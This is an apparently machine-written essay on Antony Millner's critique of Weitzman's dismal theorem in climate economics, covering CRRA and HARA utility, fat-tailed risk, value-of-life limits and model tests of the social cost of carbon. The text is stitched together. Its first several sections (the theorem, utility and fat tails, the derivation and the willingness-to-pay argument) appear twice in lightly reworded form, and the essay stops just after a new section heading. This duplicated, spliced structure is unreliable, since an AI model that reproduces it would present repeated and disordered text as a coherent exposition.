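# Millner's critique of Weitzman's dismal theorem: welfare assumptions and catastrophic risk

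## Weitzman's dismal theorem and the criticisms Millner rejects

Martin Weitzman introduced the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He proved that, under assumptions many climate economists already made, a very small probability of a disastrous future can mean there is no upper limit to what a society should give up now for a small, certain addition to its future consumption. If that is right, cost-benefit analysis of climate policy depends mostly on the worst and least understood outcomes, and long-running disputes over discount rates matter much less than economists had supposed.

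Many economists objected to the theorem, and Antony Millner's *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013) sorts their objections into three groups. Some critics accept the mathematics but deny that it matters for choosing a policy. Others doubt that the probabilities of extreme outcomes have the shape the theorem requires. A third group objects to the utility function, the formula that converts consumption into a measure of how well off people are. Millner thinks only the third objection succeeds, and he uses it to question the whole welfare framework, the set of assumptions that turns possible outcomes into one measure of how good a policy is for society.

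### Utility, risk aversion and fat tails

Climate economists mostly rank policies by expected utility. They assign each possible future a utility, multiply it by that future's probability, and add up the results. Utility depends on consumption after climate damages. An extra unit of consumption matters more to people who have little, so marginal utility (the value of that extra unit) rises as consumption falls.

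Relative risk aversion, written η, is roughly the percentage by which marginal utility rises when consumption falls by one percent. The field's standard utility function has the same η at every level of consumption, so economists call it CRRA, for constant relative risk aversion. The function is U(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η), which makes marginal utility c^(−η). Weitzman takes 2 as a plausible value of η. With that value, halving consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much, and cutting consumption to one percent of its present level makes it worth 10,000 times as much. At zero consumption, marginal utility is infinite for any positive η, and utility itself is minus infinity if η is at least 1.

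A probability distribution has a fat tail when probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme. For example, if the density falls as the tenth power of distance from the centre, going from 10 to 20 units out divides it by about a thousand. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, the same step divides the density by roughly 10^65. Millner uses "fat" only for polynomial tails, like the one in the first example. Weitzman uses it for any tail that falls more slowly than an exponential, including some, such as the log-normal's, that Millner excludes. One of Millner's concessions to the critics depends on this difference.

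### How the theorem works

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Present consumption equals 1 and future consumption, c, is uncertain. Total welfare is U(1) + βE[U(c)], where E means the average over possible futures and β is the weight on future utility. Now let society move a tiny amount of consumption into the future, with certainty. The present consumption worth giving up per unit moved is the stochastic discount factor:

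M = βE[U′(c)] / U′(1)

Here U′ is marginal utility. With CRRA utility, and with y = ln c as the logarithm of consumption, the formula becomes M = βE[e^(−ηy)]. The term e^(−ηy) grows exponentially as y falls, so M stays finite only if the probability of very low y shrinks faster than this term grows.

Suppose first that y follows a bell curve with mean μ and a known standard deviation s. The tail of a bell curve falls faster than any exponential, so M is finite and equals β·exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), an expression economists use all the time. But nobody knows s, so people have to infer it from a finite number of observations, n, and a prior, which is a distribution representing their beliefs about s before they saw the data. Weitzman uses a prior proportional to s^(−k). However many observations there are, large values of s keep some probability, which falls only as s^(−(n+k)). Averaging the bell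 curves over s gives a Student's t distribution, whose tail in y falls only as |y|^(−(n+k)). The exponential in M grows faster than this tail shrinks, so M is infinite.

Suppose η is 2 and the tail exponent n + k is 10. When log consumption falls from −20 to −21, marginal utility rises by a factor of 7.4, while probability density falls only to 0.61 of its previous value. Their product more than quadruples, and the next step down multiplies it by even more. As log consumption falls, the contributions to M shrink until it reaches −5, or 0.7 percent of present consumption, and then grow without limit. More evidence lowers this turning point but does not remove it. With a tail exponent of 100, the contributions start growing again at −50, where consumption is below a billionth of a trillionth of today's level. It is hard to say what such a consumption level could mean, which is one reason so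 many readers suspected a trick.

The proof works for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number as consumption approaches zero, not just for CRRA utility. Weitzman's formal statement puts a floor under consumption, set by a value-of-life parameter, and shows that M grows without limit as the floor drops towards zero. His argument therefore depends little on M actually being infinite.

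Weitzman connects the theorem to climate through s, which he treats as loosely related to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Using 22 published studies and an allowance for greenhouse gases that warming would release from soils and permafrost, he estimated a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", but he thought their crudeness supported his argument because the tail is fatter when less is known about it.

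### Marginal and total willingness to pay

John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, and separately Larry Karp, pointed out that M is the price of only the first tiny unit transferred. An infinite price for that unit implies that society should transfer something to the future, not that it should transfer everything. Millner gives a general proof. If society can transfer an amount a with certainty, future consumption can never fall below a, so future marginal utility can never exceed its value at a, which is finite. As a rises, the benefit of transferring another unit falls from infinity while the present welfare lost by giving it up rises, and the two are equal at exactly one amount between nothing and everything.

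That point can be modest even when M is infinite. Let η be 2, leave the future undiscounted, and let future consumption equal today's except for a one in 10,000 chance that it is zero. M is then infinite, but the best transfer is about 2.9 percent of present consumption, or about 0.6 percent if the chance of ruin is one in a million. Karp worked with a similar two-outcome lottery and found the best transfer about as sensitive to the discount rate on future utility as to the probability of catastrophe, which counts against Weitzman's claim that the tail matters far more than discounting. William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, complained that Weitzman's analysis had no policy variable. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, also stressed that the expected loss becomes indefinitely large only under limited conditions on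 uncertainty and risk aversion.

Millner accepts Weitzman's proof but disputes its premise that climate policy can transfer consumption to the future with certainty. A certain transfer would provide consumption whatever happens, even in a catastrophe, whereas cutting emissions only makes catastrophe less likely. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, so disaster remains conceivable under a wide range of policies. This seems to me the right way to describe climate policy, and it makes the problem one of changing a probability distribution rather than moving consumption.

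## Weitzman's dismal theorem and the criticisms Millner rejects

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman proved the dismal theorem, which applies to a society whose future has a very small chance of being disastrous. Under assumptions many climate economists already made, there can be no upper limit to how much that society should give up now for a small, certain addition to its future consumption. If that is right, cost-benefit analysis of climate policy depends mostly on the worst and least understood outcomes, and the long-running disputes over discount rates matter much less than economists had supposed.

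Antony Millner's *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013) sorts the many objections economists raised to the theorem into three groups. Some critics accept the mathematics but deny that it matters for choosing a policy. Others doubt that the probabilities of extreme outcomes have the shape the theorem needs. The third group blames the utility function, the formula that converts consumption into a measure of how well off people are. Millner thinks only this last objection succeeds, and he uses it to question the whole welfare framework, the set of assumptions that turns possible outcomes into one measure of how good a policy is for society.

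### Utility, risk aversion and fat tails

Climate economists mostly rank policies by expected utility. They assign a utility to each possible future, multiply it by that future's probability, and add up the results. Utility depends on consumption after climate damages. Marginal utility, the value of one more small unit of consumption, rises as consumption falls because an extra unit matters more to people who have little.

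Relative risk aversion, η, is roughly the percentage by which marginal utility rises when consumption falls by one percent. The standard utility function in the field, called constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), keeps η the same at every level of consumption. Its formula is U(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η), and marginal utility is c^(−η). Weitzman takes 2 as a plausible value of η. With that value, halving consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much, and cutting consumption to one percent of its present level makes it worth 10,000 times as much. At zero consumption, marginal utility is infinite for any positive η, and utility itself is minus infinity if η is 1 or more.

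A probability distribution has a fat tail when the probability of outcomes falls slowly as they become more extreme. If a distribution's density falls as the tenth power of distance from the centre, going from 10 to 20 units out divides the density by about a thousand. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, the same step divides it by roughly 10^65. Millner uses "fat" only for polynomial tails like the tenth-power one. Weitzman uses it for any tail that falls more slowly than an exponential, including some that Millner excludes, such as the log-normal's. One of Millner's concessions to the critics depends on this difference.

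### How the theorem works

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Present consumption equals 1, and future consumption, c, is uncertain. Total welfare is U(1) + βE[U(c)], where E means the average over possible futures and β is the weight on future utility. Now let society move a tiny amount of consumption into the future, with certainty. The present consumption worth giving up per unit moved is the stochastic discount factor:

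M = βE[U′(c)] / U′(1)

Here U′ is marginal utility. With CRRA utility, and with y = ln c as the logarithm of consumption, the formula becomes M = βE[e^(−ηy)]. As y falls, e^(−ηy) grows exponentially, so M stays finite only if the probability of very low y shrinks fast enough to compensate.

Suppose first that y follows a bell curve with mean μ and a known standard deviation s. The tail of a bell curve falls faster than any exponential, so M is finite and equals β·exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), an expression economists often use. But people don't know s and have to infer it from a finite number of observations, n, and a prior, which is a distribution that describes their beliefs about s before seeing the data. Weitzman uses a prior proportional to s^(−k). However many observations there are, large values of s keep some probability, which falls only as s^(−(n+k)). Averaging the bell curves over s gives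 a distribution (Student's t) whose tail in y falls only as |y|^(−(n+k)). An exponential eventually outgrows any polynomial, so M is infinite.

For example, if η is 2 and the tail exponent n + k is 10, a fall in log consumption from −20 to −21 multiplies marginal utility by 7.4 and probability density by only 0.61. Their product more than quadruples, and the next step down multiplies it by slightly more. The contributions to M shrink until log consumption reaches −5, or 0.7 percent of present consumption, and then grow without limit as consumption falls further. More evidence moves this turning point to a lower consumption level but doesn't remove it. With a tail exponent of 100, the contributions start growing again at −50, where consumption is below a billionth of a trillionth of today's level, and it is hard to say what such a level could mean.

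The proof works for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number as consumption approaches zero, so it does not require CRRA utility. Weitzman's argument also depends little on M being infinite. His formal statement gives consumption a lower bound that depends on a value-of-life parameter, and shows that M grows without limit as this bound approaches zero.

Weitzman connects the theorem to climate change through s, which he treats as loosely related to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. He estimated a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, based on 22 published studies and an allowance for greenhouse gases that warming would release from soils and permafrost. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". Their crudeness is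 part of his argument, because greater uncertainty about the tail of the distribution makes it fatter.

### Marginal and total willingness to pay

John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, and separately Larry Karp, pointed out that M measures only what society would give up for the first tiny unit transferred to the future. An infinite M therefore implies that society should transfer something, but not that it should transfer everything. Millner gives a general proof. If society can transfer an amount a with certainty, future consumption can never fall below a, so future marginal utility can never exceed its value at a, which is finite. As a rises, the benefit of transferring another unit falls from infinity while the sacrifice becomes more painful, and the two are equal at exactly one point between nothing and everything.

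The best transfer can be modest. Suppose η is 2, the future is undiscounted, and future consumption equals today's except for a one in 10,000 chance that it is zero. M is infinite, yet the best transfer is about 2.9 percent of present consumption. If the chance of zero consumption is one in a million, the best transfer is about 0.6 percent. Karp also used a two-outcome lottery and found the best transfer about as sensitive to the discount rate on future utility as to the probability of catastrophe, which is evidence against the idea that the tail makes discounting irrelevant. William Nordhaus, who built DICE, the most prominent economic model of climate change, objected that the theorem had no policy variable. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he also stressed that the expected loss becomes indefinitely large only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk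 aversion.

Millner grants the proof and attacks its premise. A certain transfer is a store of consumption that survives whatever happens, including the catastrophe. Cutting emissions buys nothing of the kind. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, so disaster remains conceivable under a wide range of policies, and spending only makes it less likely. He therefore lets spending change the probability distribution of future consumption, and works out when expected welfare is finite. With CRRA utility the condition is

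g(a) > 1 + γ(η − 1)

In this formula, a is the share of present consumption that goes to cutting emissions. At that level of spending, the density of warming T falls as T^(−g(a)) in the tail, so a larger g means a thinner tail. Damages shrink consumption as T^(−γ) at high temperatures. If the condition holds at every level of spending, an ordinary finite optimum exists. If it holds only above some level d, the best policy spends more than d. If it holds at no level, expected welfare is minus infinity whatever society does.

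Millner takes g = 2 from a simple model of climate sensitivity by the climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker, and γ = 2 from DICE. Welfare is then finite only if η is below 1.5. He considers DICE's damages implausibly mild, since 5°C of warming reduces output by 6.5 percent in the model. With γ = 6.7, an estimate from later work by Weitzman, η must be below 1.15, and the common choice of η = 2 exceeds both limits.

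The original theorem needed only a positive η, whereas Millner's condition sets a higher threshold, because the two models relate consumption to temperature differently. In Weitzman's model the logarithm of consumption falls linearly with temperature. A polynomial tail in temperature therefore becomes a polynomial tail in log consumption, which decays too slowly to offset exponential growth at any positive rate. Millner follows the usual climate models, in which consumption itself falls as a power of temperature. Log consumption then falls only as −γ ln T, and the probability that it lies below −L shrinks exponentially, as e^(−(g−1)L/γ). The loss of utility at that depth grows as e^((η−1)L), so whether expected welfare is finite depends on the two rates, and comparing them gives Millner's condition. Marginal utility grows faster, as e^(ηL), so M becomes infinite at a lower η than welfare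 does. With g and γ both equal to 2, M is infinite from η = 0.5 upwards, while welfare stays finite up to 1.5. Between those values the price of the first certain unit is infinite even though expected welfare is finite, much as Horowitz, Lange and Karp would expect.

So the reply works, but only under conditions that Millner himself calls poorly known, above all how g(a) behaves. It also depends on absurdly high temperatures. When η, γ and g all equal 2, each further degree of warming adds the same amount to the expected loss, whether at 10 degrees or at 1,000. And where welfare is minus infinity under every policy, expected utility can no longer rank policies. Millner addresses this by capping temperature, finding the best policy, and then raising the cap. He shows that if the best policies converge as the cap rises, they converge to spending all of present consumption. This result still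 requires spending to thin the tail. If g is 2 whatever society spends, and spending doesn't otherwise change the far tail, the term that grows without bound drops out of the comparison between policies.

### Whether the tails are fat

Critics of the statistics start with the prior, which has the form s^(−k) and is meant to express ignorance. It is the only form that favours no particular scale, so changing the units of measurement makes no difference. Millner defends the use of an uninformative prior because an expert's opinion about climate sensitivity already draws on the climate data, so using that opinion as the prior would count the data twice. But he sees no good reason why anything like climate sensitivity should set the scale of consumption growth, and the symmetry argument applies only if it does. He adds that the principle of maximum entropy, another way to express ignorance, gives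 an exponential prior for s, and that the resulting distribution of consumption growth would have a thin tail. He concludes that the statistical derivation is not robust.

A short calculation shows that the remark about the exponential prior concedes too much. If growth follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, expected marginal utility for a given s is proportional to exp(η²s²/2). Weight this by an exponential prior, e^(−bs), and integrate over s. The combined exponent, η²s²/2 − bs, is positive once s exceeds 2b/η² and keeps growing, so the integral is infinite. Observations add a factor that shrinks only as s^(−n), which is too slow to offset this growth. With this prior, the tail of log consumption falls roughly as exp(−|y|^(2/3)), up to a constant in the exponent. That is thin by Millner's definition, because it falls faster than every polynomial, but fat by Weitzman's, because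 it falls more slowly than an exponential. Weitzman's definition is the relevant one for M. However, Weitzman also makes a mistake here, stating in a footnote that M is finite whenever the prior falls faster than any polynomial. With bell-curve data, M is finite only if the prior also falls about as fast as a bell curve, with a spread below 1/η. A steep enough exponential prior would make M finite only for data with a hard lower limit, such as a uniform distribution.

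Another criticism, based on physics, is that warming by any given date has no fat tail even if climate sensitivity does. Sensitivity has a fat tail in the Roe and Baker model because warming is proportional to 1/(1 − f), where f is the strength of feedbacks such as melting ice, and a bell curve for f leaves some chance that f is close to 1. But sensitivity describes the warming after the climate has fully adjusted, and the adjustment time grows with the square of sensitivity, so a very sensitive planet also takes very long to heat up. In a stylised model that Millner uses, warming t years after a doubling of carbon dioxide cannot exceed K√t, where K is a constant, however high the sensitivity. Millner accepts this but replies that consumption may reach zero at a finite temperature. The usual damage functions leave some consumption at every temperature, even if the average temperature reaches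 the boiling point of blood. If consumption hits zero at some level of warming, K√t eventually exceeds that level, and from then on zero consumption has positive probability. Simon Dietz found that PAGE, the model behind the Stern Review, can produce zero consumption with a climate sensitivity as low as 3°C.

When η is at least 1, any positive probability of zero consumption at a finite date makes expected welfare minus infinity, even with discounting, because every finite date carries some weight. The reply is valid, but it gives up much of what made the theorem surprising. The result no longer depends on fat tails, priors or observations, only on a utility function that assigns minus infinity to zero consumption.

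### Testing climate models for fat tails

Anthoff and Tol (2022), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, looked for the problem in the models that governments use, focusing on the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more tonne of emissions. If the upper tail of its distribution follows a power law, the tail index determines whether the mean and variance are finite. The theorem holds when the index is below 1, because there is no finite mean, while an index between 1 and 2 implies a finite mean but infinite variance. The working-paper version, Anthoff and Tol (2021), describes running each of three models (DICE, PAGE and FUND) 100,000 times with randomly drawn parameters and using six estimators of the index.

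DICE and PAGE showed thin tails throughout. By the maximum-likelihood estimator the index ran from 6.6 to 18.6 in DICE and from 3.2 to 3.6 in PAGE. FUND was different, as the same estimator shows when losses in poor regions get extra weight:

| Discount rate on future utility | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.62 | 1.40 |
| 3% | 2.08 | 3.46 | 6.60 |

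In the central case (1 percent, η = 1), five of the six estimators gave an index below 1, and the sixth gave 1.77. A higher η thins the tail here, which is the reverse of its effect in the theorem. This is plausibly because, in a growing economy, a higher η also raises the rate at which the model discounts future consumption. Anthoff and Tol attribute the contrast between DICE and FUND to how damages enter. Damages in DICE take a fraction of income, so some always remains, while in FUND they are subtracted from income and can exhaust it. PAGE also subtracts them, but draws its parameters from distributions with hard limits. This fits Millner's reply on zero consumption fairly well.

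The pair also analysed 2,786 published estimates from 148 papers. The index was between about 1.0 and 1.3, depending on estimator and weighting, and they could not reject a value below 1. In the published abstract, they call this "qualified support" for the theorem. However, this is evidence about models, and the fatness of a model's tail depends on its builders' assumptions. Hwang, Reynes and Tol (2013), in *Climate Policy Under Fat-Tailed Risk*, had used DICE to study policy and found that the best carbon tax rises with uncertainty about climate sensitivity but does not accelerate as the theorem implies. That result may not carry over to a model like FUND, because DICE had a thin tail in the later test.

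A larger survey, Tol's (2025) *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, still describes the tail as thick and perhaps fat. Its raw estimates run to more than $105 million per tonne of carbon, but the analysis discards those above $7,609, the most that people could pay. An average always exists when the estimates are capped, so the analysis cannot show whether one would exist without the cap.

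## Limits on utility and the value of life

A limit on utility stops welfare from falling without bound as consumption approaches zero, much as Tol's cap limits damage estimates. Millner and Weitzman agree that the model needs some limit, but they disagree about how much of the problem it solves, because someone still has to decide how bad the worst outcome can be.

### Why unbounded utility breaks comparisons

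With η = 2, CRRA utility is −1/c, where c is consumption measured so that today's level is 1. Suppose a gamble leaves society with half of today's consumption with probability 1/2, a quarter with probability 1/4, an eighth with probability 1/8, and so on. Each outcome is half as likely as the one before and twice as bad, so each adds −1 to expected utility, and the total is minus infinity, even though average consumption under the gamble is a third of today's. A policy that leads to this gamble one time in a million and otherwise changes nothing is obviously better than one that leads to it for certain, but both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the first.

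As Millner recounts, Karl Menger showed in 1934 that a gamble of this kind, a variant of the St. Petersburg paradox, exists for every unbounded utility function. Only bounded utility functions can rank every conceivable gamble. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow showed that a weaker condition is enough when average consumption is finite. Utility must rise with consumption at a diminishing rate, and it must have a floor. The floor keeps expected utility from falling to minus infinity, and the diminishing rate keeps utility below a straight-line function of consumption, whose average is finite. CRRA utility meets Arrow's condition only if η is below 1.

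This is not enough to guarantee that M is finite, because M depends on marginal utility. If marginal utility is finite at zero consumption, M cannot exceed β times that value divided by today's marginal utility. CRRA utility does not meet this condition for any positive η.

The problem also arises in ordinary statistical work. John Geweke's *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) showed that a change in the assumed distribution or in prior information can make expected utility cease to exist under CRRA utility. Weitzman credits Geweke with the first version of the bell-curve example behind the dismal theorem.

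### Weitzman's death level

Weitzman's own limit is a starvation level of consumption, D, below which a person dies. He gives death a utility of zero and shifts CRRA utility so that it reaches zero exactly at D:

U(c) = [c^(1−η) − D^(1−η)] / (1 − η), for c at or above D

He then works out D from the way people trade money against danger. The value-of-life parameter, λ, is the rate at which extra consumption compensates someone for a small added risk of death, in multiples of current consumption. If λ is 100, a person would want 1 percent more consumption in return for an extra one in 10,000 chance of dying. For a small risk q, the expected loss is qU(1) and the compensation is worth qλU′(1). Setting these equal gives λ = U(1)/U′(1), and solving for D gives

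D(λ) = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

When η is 2, D is 1/(1 + λ). Studies of how people value their own safety suggest a λ of very roughly 100, which puts D at about 1 percent of today's consumption. Weitzman thinks λ is presumably much higher for civilisation or for life on Earth, and a λ of 1,000 puts D at about 0.1 percent. He hopes only to be accurate to within a factor of ten. He also notes that no existing climate model simulated losses of 99 percent of consumption, let alone 99.9 percent.

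Suppose society can pay a share w of its consumption to remove a probability q of a catastrophe that kills everyone. With η = 2, utility today is λ. Running the risk has an expected utility of (1 − q)λ, and paying to remove it leaves a utility of 1 + λ − 1/(1 − w). The two are equal when

w = qλ / (1 + qλ)

At q = 0.005, society would give up 33 percent of consumption if λ is 100 and 83 percent if λ is 1,000. Weitzman uses the 83 percent figure, calculated without discounting, to show how little the choice of discount rate might matter compared with the choice of λ. The example supports him on that point, but the amount society would give up is no longer infinite. For a one in a million risk and λ = 1,000, the same formula gives 0.1 percent.

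If λ stays at 1,000 and risk aversion, η, rises from 2 to 3, the most society would pay to remove the 0.005 risk falls from 83 to 70 percent. A fixed λ determines how bad death is relative to a small loss today, so a higher η only makes large sacrifices more painful. In the original theorem, by contrast, a higher η makes the worst outcomes count for more.

The limit affects the marginal price much more than the total payment. In his formal theorem, Weitzman holds marginal utility at its value at D whenever consumption would fall lower. For η = 2, that value is (1 + λ)² times today's marginal utility. A 0.005 chance of consumption falling to D adds about 51β to M when λ is 100 and about 5,010β when λ is 1,000. This increase in λ therefore raises M almost a hundredfold, while the total payment rises from a third of consumption to five-sixths. The convention is also odd, because Weitzman's utility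 function is flat below D and extra consumption would not benefit the dead.

Millner discusses this device in one sentence, objecting that it leaves utility without a derivative at D. The objection is weak because the kink makes the algebra less convenient, but λ at least refers to something people reveal when they accept or refuse dangerous work.

### Pindyck's cap on marginal utility

*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) proposes a simpler remedy, which is to cap marginal utility itself. Zero consumption usually means death, so an extra unit of consumption there should be worth a great deal, but not an infinite amount. Pindyck suggests that the cap might approach the value of a statistical life, or some multiple of it to allow for lost future generations. This confuses the total loss from dying, which the value of a life measures, with the value of one more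 unit of consumption to somebody close to death, which is what the cap limits. In Weitzman's function with η = 2, a λ of 100 implies a cap of about 10,000 times today's marginal utility.

Pindyck's model sets consumption equal to 1/(1 + T) after T degrees of warming, so 10°C destroys 91 percent of it, compared with 19 percent in DICE. He compares a thin-tailed exponential distribution of warming with a fat-tailed Pareto distribution, choosing both so that the chance of exceeding 4.5°C is about 10 percent. Marginal utility rises with warming up to some temperature and then stays constant, possibly after a jump. In one example, it doubles at 15°C to 512 times today's level and stays there. The table uses his formulas to give expected marginal utility for this example and four other cases, with η = 2. Expected marginal utility equals M if the future is undiscounted.

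| Warming at which marginal utility stops rising | Cap, in multiples of today's | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 36 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| 15°C, with doubling | 512 | 23.4 | 13.1 |
| 100°C | 10,201 | 63 | 13.0 |
| 1,000°C | 1,002,001 | 298 | 13.0 |
| Never | none | infinite | 13.0 |

The thin-tailed distribution gives the stronger case for cutting emissions when the cap is low, because it puts more probability on moderately bad warming and the cap removes the extra weight of anything worse. Pindyck finds that this holds for caps up to nearly 10°C, or up to 6°C if marginal utility triples at the cap. He concludes that a tail's fatness alone cannot determine how strict climate policy should be.

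The higher caps in the table, however, support Weitzman's argument. A λ of 100 and 1,000 implies the caps at 100°C and 1,000°C. Raising the cap from the first to the second leaves the thin-tailed answer unchanged but multiplies the fat-tailed answer by almost five. In Weitzman's own model, where log consumption has the polynomial tail, M eventually rises almost in proportion to the cap.

Pindyck also warns against pricing catastrophes one at a time. If society faced twelve of them and would pay 10 percent of GDP to avoid each one alone, it could not pay 120 percent to avoid them all. Weitzman's formula for η = 2 gives a feasible total of about 57 percent of consumption for removing all twelve, or a little under 5 percent each.

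### Millner's smooth alternative

Millner prefers a function with no kink, which economists already use in finance. Its name is harmonic absolute risk aversion, or HARA:

U(c) = ζ(ν + c/η)^(1−η)

The constant ν keeps the bracket above zero even when consumption is zero, so utility and marginal utility both stay finite there. As ν approaches zero, the function approaches CRRA. The scale factor ζ must be negative when η exceeds 1, or utility would fall as consumption rises. The working paper gives the condition as ζ(1 − 1/η) > 0, which requires a positive ζ in that case, so the sign appears to be reversed. The sign does not affect M, because ζ cancels when one marginal utility is divided by another.

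Relative risk aversion is now c/(ν + c/η), which is zero at zero consumption and rises towards η as consumption grows. Millner illustrates the effect by setting η to 4 and giving log consumption a Cauchy distribution, a Student's t with one degree of freedom and extremely fat tails. The standard Cauchy implies a chance of nearly 5 percent that future consumption is below a thousandth of today's. M changes by a factor of about 10^8 between ν = 0.001 and ν = 1, but varies little for larger ν. Millner suggests that utility with ν above 1 might be a good replacement for CRRA utility when risks have fat tails.

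### Whether the limit is arbitrary

Weitzman had anticipated this kind of answer. He wrote that anyone can cap utility or cut off a probability distribution, but that doing so only replaces infinity with an "arbitrarily large but finite number" that depends on the cap. More data weaken this dependence for any fixed λ, but the theorem implies that they never remove it.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, adds that real societies would not spend all their output on avoiding a catastrophe, so some limit must exist. He objects that the answer then depends on "obscure details" of how the analyst thins or truncates the tail. Nordhaus also criticizes CRRA utility for producing extreme results. Weitzman replies that Nordhaus uses the same function in his own climate model, and that the criticism therefore shows how fragile that model's conclusions are.

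Millner replies that the finite number need not be large. With HARA utility and parameters he considers perfectly reasonable, M is of order 1 even under a fat-tailed distribution. Only someone who treats CRRA as the natural starting point would call the change to HARA arbitrary, and he suspects that economists have turned a convenient tool into a theory of what matters. The axioms behind expected utility don't imply any particular utility function. As a sign that CRRA may be too cautious, he cites Nordhaus's illustrative calculations, which suggest that people would not pay a very large amount to avoid killer asteroids.

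The reply is correct as a matter of logic, but a few calculations that Millner does not make cast doubt on the parameters. Marginal utility under HARA is highest at zero consumption, so M can never exceed

β[(ν + 1/η)/ν]^η

With η = 4 and ν = 1, the ceiling is 2.4β, so society today would give up at most 2.4 units of consumption to provide future people with one, even if they were certain to have nothing otherwise. M is insensitive to the tail here because destitution is only a fairly mild misfortune under this utility function.

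Any ν of 1 or more also implies relative risk aversion below 1 at today's consumption, well short of the value of 2 that Weitzman finds plausible. Lowering ν to 0.25 raises risk aversion to 2 and the ceiling on M to 16β, which is still modest and is the best case for Millner's reply. But other HARA functions with the same risk aversion today have much higher ceilings. The ceiling is about 600β when η = 2.1 and ν = 0.024, and more than 40,000β when η = 2.01 and ν = 0.0025. Evidence about how people at today's average consumption handle ordinary risks cannot distinguish these three functions. Choices by much poorer people might, because at a tenth of today's consumption the functions imply risk aversion of about 0.4, 1.4 and 1.9 respectively.

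Weitzman's λ provides another check. If zero consumption is as bad as death, each HARA function implies a value of life, equal to the utility lost in going from today's consumption to nothing, divided by today's marginal utility. For η = 4 the results are:

| ν | Relative risk aversion today | Ceiling on M, in multiples of β | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 16 | 4.7 |
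| 0.047 | 3.4 | 1,600 | 100 |
| 0.0191 | 3.7 | 39,000 | 1,000 |

At ν = 1, losing everything is only 1.6 times as bad as losing a year's consumption valued at today's marginal utility. Society would pay about 0.8 percent of consumption to avoid a 0.005 chance of losing everything, compared with 33 percent under Weitzman's lower λ. Matching even the value people place on their own lives requires a ν of about 0.05, and Millner's graph shows that M is very sensitive to ν there. Giving death a separate, lower utility would allow a high ν for the living, but then most of the badness of a catastrophe would come from that separate utility and not from the HARA function.

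Weitzman therefore has the stronger argument here, though "arbitrarily large" overstates his case. Evidence on the value of life constrains the answer somewhat, and paying a third of consumption is very different from paying all of it. The remaining disagreement is about how much worse the end of civilisation is than the deaths of the individuals in it, and choosing between smooth and kinked functions cannot resolve it.

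### Whether very unlikely events drop out

Millner's second reply would make the size of M matter much less. He argues that even an enormous limit on utility affects only the measured level of welfare, not the ranking of policies. He relies on a theorem from Chichilnisky's *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks* (2000). Suppose utility is bounded and policy x has a higher expected utility than policy y. Then there is some positive probability ε such that x still has the higher expected utility however both policies' outcomes are changed on events whose total probability is below ε. Millner concludes that even a very large negative bound on utility "dispatches with the dismal theorem entirely" when choosing between policies.

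The theorem is true, but ε depends on which two policies are being compared, as Chichilnisky notes. To see how, let Δ be the gap in expected utility between the policies, and let R be the difference between the highest and lowest possible utility. Changing outcomes on an event of probability p can move each policy's expected utility by at most pR, so it can close the gap by at most 2pR. The ranking is guaranteed to hold only if p is below Δ/(2R). With Δ = 0.01 and R = 100, that threshold is 0.00005, or one in 20,000. A 1 percent risk is 200 times the threshold and may well decide the ranking.

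Under Weitzman's utility function with η = 2 and λ = 1,000, for example, a policy cost of 1 percent of consumption lowers utility by about 0.01. If the policy removes a probability q of total catastrophe, it raises expected utility by 1,000q, so it is worth its cost whenever q is above roughly one in 100,000. If λ is 100, q has to be above roughly one in 10,000. Utility is bounded in both cases, but the ranking still depends on a very unlikely event and on the size of the bound. Lowering ν towards zero in Millner's function has the same effect, because it increases R and shrinks the range of probabilities that society can safely ignore.

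Policy choice usually involves more than two options, which makes the guarantee weaker still. A government deciding how much to spend has to compare neighbouring levels of spending. Near the best level, neighbouring levels have almost the same expected utility, so the government can ignore only events whose probability is close to zero. With unbounded utility, an event of any probability, however small, can overturn any ranking if its outcome is bad enough. The theorem rules out this worst feature of unbounded utility, but it doesn't give a single probability threshold below which risks stop mattering in every decision.

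Chichilnisky drew a lesson almost opposite to Millner's. She regards expected utility's insensitivity to rare events as a defect that biases cost-benefit analysis against projects to prevent catastrophes. Her alternative axioms require a ranking to respond to both rare and common events. They lead to a weighted sum of ordinary expected utility and a second term that depends only on extreme states of the world. If there are infinitely many states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the second term can be the level that utility approaches as the numbers grow.

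The threshold calculation weakens both her complaint and Millner's reassurance. Bounded expected utility weights a rare event in proportion to its probability and its harm, and that weight can be very large. With λ = 1,000, Weitzman's formula implies that a society facing a 1 percent chance of catastrophe would give up 91 percent of its consumption to remove that risk.

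## Differing attitudes to risk and changing population

A limit on how bad life can get for each person does not guarantee a limit on how bad an outcome can be for society. Millner shows this with an example in which people all consume the same amount but differ in risk aversion. This matters for climate policy because governments need a social utility function, and evidence about individuals may not be enough to provide one.

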